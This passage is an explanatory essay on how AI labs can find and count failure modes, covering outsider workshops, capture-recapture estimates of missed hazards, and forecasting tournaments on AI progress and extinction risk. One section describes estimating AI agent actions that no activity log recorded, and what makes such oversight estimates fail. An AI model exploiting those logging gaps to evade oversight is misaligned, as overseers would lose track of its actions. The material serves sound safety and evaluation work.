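Companies publish little about their risk workshops, but *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes one that included many outsiders. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, invited more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices on 5 and 6 March 2026 to discuss how chatbots should respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The participants were technical and policy staff from several leading AI labs, heads of mental health organisations, researchers, evaluators, and people who had experienced suicidal crises or self-harm.

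Participants considered how a chatbot can recognise that someone is at risk, what it should reply, when it should direct the person to human help, and how a company can check whether this works without invading users' privacy. The organisers wanted to find out where the different professions agreed and turn that into detailed guidance. The workshop started from a danger the companies already knew about, so it focused more on understanding and handling that danger than on finding unknown ones.

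Even so, outsiders can identify more failure modes within a known risk. People with personal experience told Saltz and Leibowicz beforehand that emergency intervention can go badly, and some people in crisis avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. A chatbot that responds to every sign of danger with a helpline number would do little for them. An engineer might not think of this, but the labs' staff may well have known it already, and there is no earlier list of the failure modes they had identified to check.

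Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their paper to prepare for the workshop and edited it only lightly afterwards, so it does not record what any company changed as a result. Participants could repeat what they heard but needed permission to name the speaker or the speaker's organisation. The rule probably makes people more open, but it also prevents anyone from counting what the outsiders contributed.

### Counting what outsiders add

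The lab with the email assistant could run a workshop that allows such a count without publishing the contributors' names. It needs three groups of ten: people who built the assistant, employees from other parts of the company for comparison, and outsiders, including a fraud investigator, someone who works with victims of domestic violence, and a few ordinary users.

Everyone gets the same briefing, including an hour with the assistant on a test account. The facilitator also says at the start that the last part of the day will be about fixes. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), a report on a pilot workshop about AI for detecting disease outbreaks, credits such an announcement with making experts more willing to discuss misuse in detail. That is the organisers' impression, as they had no comparison group, but the announcement is easy to make.

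#### Separate lists

The facilitator then tells all 30 people that it is a year after launch and the lab has withdrawn the assistant because of the harm it did. They have 40 minutes to write down what happened, alone and in silence, with one failure on each card. A code on the back records the writer's group. Each card must be specific enough for a developer to act on. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave their workshop teams the same rule in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They considered "mental health" too vague a risk for a companion chatbot, but accepted a relationship in which the chatbot flatters the user.

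Groups don't see each other's cards at this stage, because what people read first affects what they think of. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) showed this with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams started from risks listed by AI practitioners, and six from the same number of risks generated by language models playing roles such as parent or pharmacist. The teams with the practitioners' list went on to name 15.6 risks on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. Both named 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference was entirely in indirect ones. The choice of list seems to matter, but with so few teams, and none that started without a list, the experiment can't show that the practitioners' list made people think of fewer risks than they would have on their own.

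If the lab keeps the lists apart, the outsiders will spend part of their time on failures it already knows. To make up for this, the lab can show them the developers' list once all the cards are in and give them another 20 minutes to write more. It should count those later cards separately. If it does the same for the ten other employees, it can also compare the two groups when both know what is already on the list.

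#### Pooling

Next, people read their cards aloud in turn, as in Klein's premortem, and discuss them. Some failures will only come up in conversation. The domestic violence worker might mention a couple who share a tablet, and an engineer might then realise that the assistant's notifications appear on every device signed in to the account. The facilitator writes such ideas on cards of another colour and notes who contributed, since they came from more than one group. To find out whether outsiders improve the discussion itself, the lab would have to hold several discussions with them and several without.

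Someone then has to remove the duplicates, and the result depends heavily on how they decide what counts as one. An engineer writes "sends a message to the wrong person" on a card, and the domestic violence worker writes "answers a former husband's friendly question about where she lives now". If the lab merges these as two privacy failures, the outsider will seem to have added nothing. But asking the user to confirm each recipient's address would fix only the engineer's problem, because the former husband is the intended recipient. A sensible rule is to merge two cards only if the same fix would prevent both failures. The lab should settle on the rule before anyone reads the cards, and the people who apply it shouldn't know which group wrote which card.

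#### Blind scoring

Judges could guess who wrote a card from its wording, since an engineer's will probably name a piece of software and a domestic violence worker's will describe a person. To avoid this, an editor who takes no further part can rewrite all the cards in the same plain style and shuffle them. The judges then decide whether each failure could happen and how bad it would be. Where possible, they should try to reproduce it on a test account.

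For the rest, they have to rely on judgement. Govers and colleagues had five outside raters score every idea for plausibility, likelihood, severity and other qualities. The raters' agreement was 0.71, where 1 means they all ranked the ideas in the same order. That is good enough to compare groups, though the raters had only general knowledge of companion chatbots. For the email assistant, some judges need to know how it works, and they should not have written any of the cards.

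The judges should decide whether a failure is new to the lab by checking the developers' list, not by how original the idea sounds. In the work by Zhou and colleagues, the risk that people become too dependent on a chatbot received the highest possible novelty score, although earlier research had already documented it.

Suppose the workshop produces these invented results, and no new failure appears in both columns:

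| | Ten other employees | Ten outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 90 | 70 |
| Different failure modes | 50 | 40 |
| Judged valid | 40 | 27 |
| Valid, but already on the developers' list | 34 | 15 |
| Valid and new | 6 | 12 |

The employees identified 40 valid failure modes and the outsiders identified 27, but only 15 percent of the employees' were new, compared with 44 percent of the outsiders'. Inviting outsiders gave the lab 12 new failure modes, six more than it would have gained by asking more of its own people.

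Even that could be luck, because if each of the 18 new failure modes had been equally likely to come from either group, the outsiders would still have found 12 or more about 12 percent of the time. One unusually inventive guest could also account for much of the gap. The same two-to-one result across four such workshops with different people would be much more convincing, since the outsiders would find 48 or more of 72 failure modes by chance less than half a percent of the time.

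The lab should then record what it does about each new failure mode. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that each held a premortem early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and almost as many remedies. Many of the reasons concerned overly complicated games, yet few teams simplified theirs.

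## Two contractors listing the hazards of one military system

The British Ministry of Defence wanted equipment for a land-based mobile platform and paid two companies to develop competing proposals. Each company had to keep its own log of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) uses the two logs to estimate how many hazards both companies missed.

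The two teams were well matched. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard. Both used HAZOP, the established method of applying words such as "no" and "more" to each step, along with checklists and experience from similar projects. A ministry assessor judged the main safety engineers on both teams to be at least competent practitioners. The companies spent 344 and 350 hours on a group of tasks that included the first hazard list, but nobody recorded the time spent on finding hazards alone.

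Independent safety auditors then matched the two logs, once halfway through the project phase and once at the end. Different auditors did the two comparisons, and the later auditors did not see the earlier results. Some pairs were easy to match, but others took judgement. For example, "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" may not be the same hazard, because the second phrase could also mean that the noise gives away soldiers' position. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, where the other wrote only "human error". Contractor 2 missed excessive vibration and Contractor 1 missed inadequate ventilation, though both hazards look obvious afterwards.

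| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one contractor | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The midpoint figures leave out some optional enhancements that the ministry later dropped. At that stage, only Contractor 2 had found 11 of the hazards, and only Contractor 1 had found another 23. Some of these differences arose because the companies were designing different solutions, so a hazard in one design may not have existed in the other. Others were omissions, and the ministry told the winning company about some hazards it might have missed.

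### From two lists to a total

The estimated totals come from capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. If half the frogs in a later catch have marks, she concludes that she marked about half the frogs in the pond.

For hazards, let N be the unknown total, N1 and N2 the lengths of the two lists, and N12 the number of hazards on both. Contractor 2 found N12 of the N1 hazards that Contractor 1 had found. If it was equally good at finding all the other hazards, it found the same share of the total:

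N12 / N1 = N2 / N, and therefore N = N1 × N2 / N12.

At the midpoint, Contractor 2 had found 22 of Contractor 1's 45 hazards, or 49 percent. If Contractor 2's 33 hazards were also 49 percent of the total, the total was 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5, so about 11 or 12 hazards were on neither list. At the end, the same calculation gives a total of 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, so about one hazard was on neither list.

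These estimates are affected by luck because they depend on how many hazards happen to appear on both lists. The usual 95 percent range for the midpoint total runs from about 56 to 78, so the companies could have missed none or more than 20. Luck matters most when the overlap is small. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) gives an example in which two catches of 41 and 62 frogs have six frogs in common. The simple formula gives a total of 424 frogs, but he recommends a corrected version, (N1 + 1)(N2 + 1)/(N12 + 1) − 1, which gives 377. The correction changes almost nothing for the contractors' lists.

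Caseley and colleagues suggest that the later figures look better because the companies' work had matured. That is probably part of the reason, since Contractor 2 had eight more hazards on its list by the end. But the estimated total also fell by about 20, and the number of hazards on at least one list fell by ten, which a more thorough search shouldn't cause. The companies may have changed their designs or merged entries, or the later auditors may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. If they had accepted 30 pairs instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7, with about four hazards missing from both lists instead of one. Asking both sets of auditors to match both pairs of lists would have shown how much of the improvement came from the matching.

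### Severity, experience and accident reports

The contractors agreed less about how bad the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed at the end. They were one step apart on seven, two steps apart on three, and three steps apart on two, where one company rated the accident as negligible and the other as catastrophic. Most of the large gaps had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. With only one list, the ministry would not have known to look for an explanation. A second team can therefore help rate known risks as well as find new ones.

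The paper also describes work from 1985 by Suokas, a safety researcher in Finland, who had several people or teams analyse the same system and proposed three measures:

- Reliability is the share of all hazards found in the experiment that one person or team found.
- Coverage is the share that one method found, out of the hazards that the method is designed to look for.
- Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had found.

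Suokas's "validity" measures how complete a list is, not whether the items on it are real. HAZOP scored 89 percent for coverage and 71 percent for validity. In one case, analysts missed more than 40 percent of the hazards in one part of a system. In another, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. A single case proves little, but this one is a reason for a lab not to assume that the most experienced outsider will produce the best list.

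At the end of the ministry's project, the two companies scored 87 and 89 percent for reliability. This measure only counts hazards that somebody found, so a danger both teams overlook lowers neither score. Accident reports can reveal such hazards, but they arrive too late to help with a launch. Capture-recapture is an attempt to estimate how many hazards everyone missed, early enough to look for them.

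### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, that whoever compares the lists can match them reliably, and that all hazards are equally easy to find. The last assumption is plainly false.

Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones. Both teams find all 20 obvious hazards, and each finds ten obscure ones, with two found by both. Each team therefore has 30 hazards, with 22 in common, and the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 22, or about 41. The teams have found 38 between them, so the estimate implies that about three are missing, when the real number is 32. The estimate is too low because the obvious hazards make each team look much better at finding hazards than it is.

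This is a known problem in software inspection, where several people read the same document or code to find faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates how many faults remain. Geer describes Vander Wiel and Votta's remedy, which is to sort the faults by how easy they are to find and make a separate estimate for each group. In the example, this gives 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 obvious hazards and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 obscure ones, and both figures are correct. But the second estimate depends on only two hazards that both contractors found. If they had both found just one, the estimate would be 100, and if they had both found three, it would be about 33.

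Two lists can't show whether the formula's assumptions hold. They provide counts of the hazards only one team found, those only the other found, and those both found. The formula uses all three counts to estimate three unknowns, the total number of hazards and each team's success rate, which leaves no information for testing the assumptions. Geer recommends at least three independent tests of the same software. With more than two lists, researchers can also use models that allow some faults to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favoured one such model, Mh-JK, but that people had little experience of applying the method in practice.

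Teams that talk to each other or use the same checklist will list too many of the same hazards, which also makes the estimate too low. This may have happened with the ministry's contractors, since both used HAZOP under the same standard. Teams with different specialities can cause the opposite error. If engineers look only for technical failures in an email assistant and a fraud investigator looks only for scams, their lists may have nothing in common, even if everyone found everything in their own field. The formula then divides by zero. A lab that chooses outsiders because they think differently from its staff may therefore improve its list of failure modes but estimate less accurately how many remain.

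False findings also raise the estimate, because two teams rarely report the same one. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, using a long computer-checked proof with a complete index of which parts relied on which others. About 18 percent of the links found by a simple text search were false, and an estimate that combined the search with the index was 22 percent too high. They point out that this follows from the algebra when one list is complete, since 1 / 0.818 = 1.22.

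### AI auditors and AI agents' logs

Researchers have started to use capture-recapture on AI systems' work. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions VSAT, a system that estimates how complete an AI's security audit of a web application is. The AI audits the application from several angles, and VSAT treats each angle as a separate search.

Repeated AI searches are probably not independent. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. On average, 57 percent of what one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reported also appeared in another run. If the runs were independent, this overlap would mean that each had found 57 percent of all the bugs, for a total of about 4,900 bugs. But a typical run found only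 7.6 percent of the bugs the maintainers fixed, and using the maintainers' list as the second search gives an estimated total of about 36,000.

Neither total is reliable, because agents tend to find the same bugs as each other and different bugs from people. Other models found a bug 87 percent of the time when all nine Luna runs found it, but only 5 percent of the time when none did. So even switching to another company's model may not provide an independent search.

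*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) contains similar evidence. An AI reviewer flagged 10.7 percent of defective programs in one reading, and 30 percent in at least one of eight readings. If the readings had been independent and the programs equally difficult, eight readings would have flagged about 60 percent. Pooling 20 readings from three families of models raised the figure to 48 percent. However, the 20 readings also flagged 36 percent of the correct programs, compared with 16 percent for the eight readings.

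People working with AI still seem to miss problems that people working without it find. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes an experiment in which penetration testers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, worked either with or without a language model. The group with a model found 104 different problems and the group without one found 62, including 46 that both groups found. Some of the 16 problems that only the unaided testers found were serious. The formula gives a total of about 140 problems, of which the testers had found 120. The real total is higher if some problems were much easier to find than others.

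Theodoro used capture-recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. His main experiment had two kinds of activity log, which he deliberately interrupted, and a record of what had changed in the system by the end. The 95 percent range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs he excluded for technical faults count as failures. With the two activity logs alone, the range contained the true number in only ten of the 277 runs, because each interruption affected both logs at once.

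From this and four earlier studies, he concluded that the method needs six conditions:

- No trusted counter already numbers every action, since otherwise the auditor could just read the last number.
- The auditor can match records of the same action exactly.
- At least two logs record each action individually, whatever route it took, and no log loses a whole batch together.
- One source is of a different kind from the others.
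- Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible to that source as the rest.
- The range allows for records that go missing in blocks.

Theodoro warns that a bad estimate looks just like a good one. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the end record couldn't show. The estimate's range was barely wider than before but contained the true number only 19 percent of the time. An auditor therefore has to check the conditions by studying how the logs work. A lab with two lists of failure modes likewise has to find out who spoke to whom, what both teams read beforehand, and what neither could see.

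### Two teams at an AI lab

Suppose an internal team finds 40 failure modes in the email assistant and an external team finds 30, with 20 on both lists. Together they have found 50, and the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, which leaves about ten that neither team found. The 95 percent range for the total is roughly 50 to 70.

Decisions that may seem minor can change the result considerably. If a stricter judge accepts only 16 matches, the teams have found 54 hazards and the estimated total is 75, which leaves 21 to find. If a more generous judge accepts 24, only four remain. If all the matches are sound but ten of the unmatched findings are false, six from the internal team and four from the external one, the estimated total falls to 44 and about four remain. This is another reason to check the findings and settle the matching rule before making the estimate.

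The estimate is most useful as a warning. Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* (2014) gives a made-up example in which a company's engineers find 40 bugs, outside researchers find 20, and only four bugs are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 40 × 20 / 4 = 200, although the company knows of only 56. (The post gives 100 because it divides the four shared bugs by the outsiders' 20 finds instead of the engineers' 40.) An AI lab with such a small overlap has a good reason to pay for another search before launch. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the product is safe, because both teams may have found only the obvious failures. Microsoft Research also warns that nobody can count bugs of a kind that nobody has thought of yet. Both teams could list every way a stranger might steer the email assistant and still not consider what its summaries might reveal to a violent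 partner.

A lab can check its teams against failures it already knows about. In experiments that Takamatsu and colleagues describe, researchers put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of several documents and asked professionals to inspect the documents. The lab could undo some old fixes in a test copy of the assistant and count how many of the restored failures each team finds. It should include some failures that were hard to find the first time.

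In this example, ten of the external team's 30 failure modes are new to the lab, or one in three. This may not be due to the team's outside perspective, because the proportion was the same at the midpoint of the ministry's project, when 11 of Contractor 2's 33 hazards were new to Contractor 1. Those two teams had similar skills, the same instructions and the same method. Some of the 11 may reflect differences in design, but the comparison suggests that a second independent team can add a lot without being any more diverse than the first. To find out whether outsiders add more than that, the lab would need a third list, from another team of its own staff.

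Giving the second team a different method might also help. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups and had them analyse train doors, car brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA is a technique for finding unsafe interactions between parts, even when no part has failed. Students identified more distinct safety requirements with it than with two older techniques, but it took beginners longer.

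## Forecasting tournaments: superforecasters and domain experts on AI

When the two contractors gave the same hazard different severities, the ministry could not find out which was right. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking about things that anyone can check later, such as whether a president will still be in office at the end of the year. Each participant gives a probability. Once the date has passed, the organisers usually score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64.

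Much of the case for asking outside forecasters comes from one tournament. Starting in 2011, IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, had several research groups compete on the same questions about world affairs. The questions covered periods from a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The Good Judgment Project, which used volunteers, won. Its best method of combining their forecasts beat the simple average of its own control group by 60 percent and the other research groups by 40 percent, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

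The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, including a control group that worked alone with no training, so the researchers could see what helped. *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes the win to training against common biases, work in teams and prediction markets, better formulas for combining forecasts, and moving the most accurate volunteers into elite teams. These volunteers, who became known as superforecasters, are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

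Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the project showed ordinary people could match experts in some fields and perhaps beat them. This supports bringing in outsiders, but the project had years of scores to select them by, and its questions had quick answers. Although a lab can hire people who have already passed that selection, it can't be sure that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI, or to dangers decades away.

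### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, then ran a modified tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of catastrophe. The 172 questions included some that would resolve within two years and others about human extinction by 2100.

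Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. The process is somewhat like a Delphi panel, in which experts answer a questionnaire in rounds, but participants also had to write out their reasons at every stage, and they produced more than five million words.

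The organisers paid participants bonuses for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, calls this reciprocal scoring.

By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger doubts that experts simply worry more about everything, because the two groups gave almost identical answers, about 0.004 percent, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Forecasters can start from a historical rate for those risks.

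In their first private forecasts, the experts had put the risk of extinction from AI at 6 percent and the superforecasters had put it at 0.5 percent. After months of argument, the gap in percentage points had halved, but the ratio between the groups' forecasts had fallen only from 12 to about 8. Karger said that news about AI safety during those months might explain even this narrowing. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result.

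The tournament's format probably didn't help. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. He knew his dozen teammates only by their usernames, most of them anonymous. Another participant kept wanting to set up a call. A third commenter said that 51 percent of experts and 19 percent of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

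The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half sceptical, who had eight weeks and could talk by video. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median forecast moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

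A lab that invites both superforecasters and domain experts should expect two different estimates of the risk. The experts' knowledge of the subject is a reason to favour their estimate, but, as with Team B, part of their alarm may reflect whom the organisers were able to recruit. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has worried for many years about AI causing human extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

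Probability estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, the median chance of extinction from AI was 2 percent. When it asked the same people again and showed them the known odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number on offer, whatever it was. Nobody has repeated the test on superforecasters or experts, who should be less easily swayed. Still, a lab that wants a probability for a rare disaster should ask in more than one way before relying on the answer.

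### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts working within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3 percent.

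Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, a large gain for very little work. Mandel and colleagues also got a large gain for very little work by averaging the British analysts' probabilities.

Forecasters compared less favorably with two formulas that used no knowledge of the subject. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend line. The questions somewhat favored the formulas, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a lab should draw the trend line before paying anyone for a forecast. For the email assistant, the lab might take the rate of wrongly deleted messages in each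 test version so far and extend the trend to launch.

AI was where forecasters did worst. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
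| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong, but this shouldn't count as four separate victories because the same rapid progress in language models drove all four results.

Experts did better on AI, but the two groups may have scored equally overall partly because experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also overestimated, by more than superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. In these examples, experts expected more change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where change came quickly, but less accurate on climate technology, where it came slowly. The AI results,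 which favour experts, are therefore more useful to an AI company than the equal overall score.

The institute also couldn't use accuracy on these questions to decide whom to believe on extinction, because the correlations between participants' short-term scores and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Reciprocal scoring is another possible guide, since the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other well.

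### When a crowd's errors cancel

Why did combining forecasts help so much in general and so little on AI? A short piece of algebra explains it. Let T be the truth, x one person's forecast, and m the average of everyone's forecasts. Each person's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over all the forecasters. Forecasts lie above and below their own average by equal amounts, so the (x − m) terms add up to zero and the middle term disappears. The average of (x − m)² is the variance, a measure of how much the forecasters disagree. Rearranging what remains gives:

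(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − variance

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. The variance can't be negative, so the crowd's error is never larger than the average member's, though it can easily be larger than the best member's.

Suppose the true value is 50 and two people forecast 40 and 60. Each has a squared error of 100, so the average squared error is 100. Each forecast is also 10 away from the average forecast of 50, so the variance is 100. The crowd's squared error is the average squared error minus the variance, or 100 − 100 = 0.

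If the two people instead forecast 20 and 40, their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. The forecasts are as far apart as before, so the variance is still 100, and the crowd's squared error is 500 − 100 = 400. This matches the average forecast of 30, which is 20 too low. The same disagreement now removes only a fifth of the average squared error, because both people guessed too low.

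The Olympiad question was a more extreme case of this. Gold-level performance happened, so the truth counts as 100. If we treat each group as one forecaster, with the superforecasters at 2.3 and the experts at 8.6, their squared errors are 9,545 and 8,354, which average about 8,950. The variance between the two forecasts is about 10. Combining them therefore removes only about a tenth of 1 percent of the average error, and the result, 8,940, is worse than the experts' own. The tournament used medians, for which the identity isn't exact, but a median also can't correct an error that nearly all forecasters make in the same direction. Across the 38 questions, errors fell on both sides often enough for the median to help.

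Adding a forecaster who errs in the opposite direction from the group can improve the group's average more than adding one who is nearly right. Suppose the true value is 50 and two forecasters say 20 and 40, for an average of 30. A third who says 60 is no more accurate than the one who said 40, but she raises the average to 40 and cuts the group's squared error from 400 to 100.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, who were generally a little too optimistic. When they predicted something in "six months", a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

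This weakens the case that outsiders correct insiders' blind spots. Company leaders see models before release, which should help them predict progress. But they also want to impress investors, and someone who always predicts rapid progress will look perceptive whenever progress is rapid. Todd compared public statements, most of which include no probability that could be scored properly. The comparison was also about how capable AI would become, and leaders who are right about that may still underestimate what could go wrong with it.

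### Forecasting something that may already have happened

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how language models might affect biological risk. The institute asked specialists and superforecasters how much more likely a human-caused epidemic would become if models reached certain levels of skill, and when they expected models to reach them. One level was matching a strong team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Many respondents expected this to take years, but tests from around the same time suggested that a model might already have done it.

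Misjudging what AI models can already do is a different problem from misjudging what they will do in the future. A superforecaster isn't needed to predict when a model will pass a test if someone can give it the test today. Outsiders who lack access to the model, or time to run the experiment, have to guess at something the lab can measure. Before a lab asks a panel about a capability, it should check whether its newest model already has that capability and tell the panel the result.

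The institute now asks for AI forecasts much more often. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a large public sample, roughly once a month. Only a few of its questions have answers so far, and one early result resembles earlier findings.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented there that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three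 different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI could already solve.

One result can't show which group on the panel is most accurate, but the groups' forecasts can already be compared with each other. In the first three surveys, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry on every question about the pace of progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. Individuals disagreed a great deal, but their professions didn't explain it. A lab that invites outsiders from several professions to forecast AI progress may therefore get much the same average forecast as it would from one profession.

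### AI systems as forecasters

A lab may soon have little reason to pay people for this kind of rating. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity here means that the difference was too small to detect. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had thought a year earlier that AI systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

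Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, had objected to such comparisons earlier in the year in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The paper points out that the superforecasters' scores date from 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where fast access to data matters more than judgement. And with new systems tested every two weeks, one may eventually overtake the superforecasters by luck.

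Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids the old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points in summer 2026. That lead is far too small to rule out chance, and a calculation from the published significance figure indicates that a true lead of about six points for either side would also fit the data. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

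Wilson also found that adding more AI forecasters made the team worse. A team of the ten best systems almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points. A crowd has a smaller error than its average member, but weaker members make that average worse.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which questions the result covers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how quickly the advantage fades on other kinds. One of his examples is conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. Labs need answers to questions like these. Whoever decides the email assistant's permissions wants to know how much more likely a serious leak becomes if the assistant can send messages without asking.

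For ordinary questions, software already saves a lot of money and time. Alexander estimates that a superforecasting team used to cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks. A lab that can get comparable probabilities from software could estimate the likelihood of every failure mode on its list, and spend its budget for outsiders on finding more failure modes.

### Somebody has to write the questions

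In all these contests, forecasters received their questions from someone else. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team spent about six months defining the terms in the 2022 tournament, including a three-page definition of an AI-caused catastrophe. This work was necessary because earlier surveys had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, and no one could compare the answers. It also meant that the organisers had done most of the work of identifying failure modes before the tournament began.

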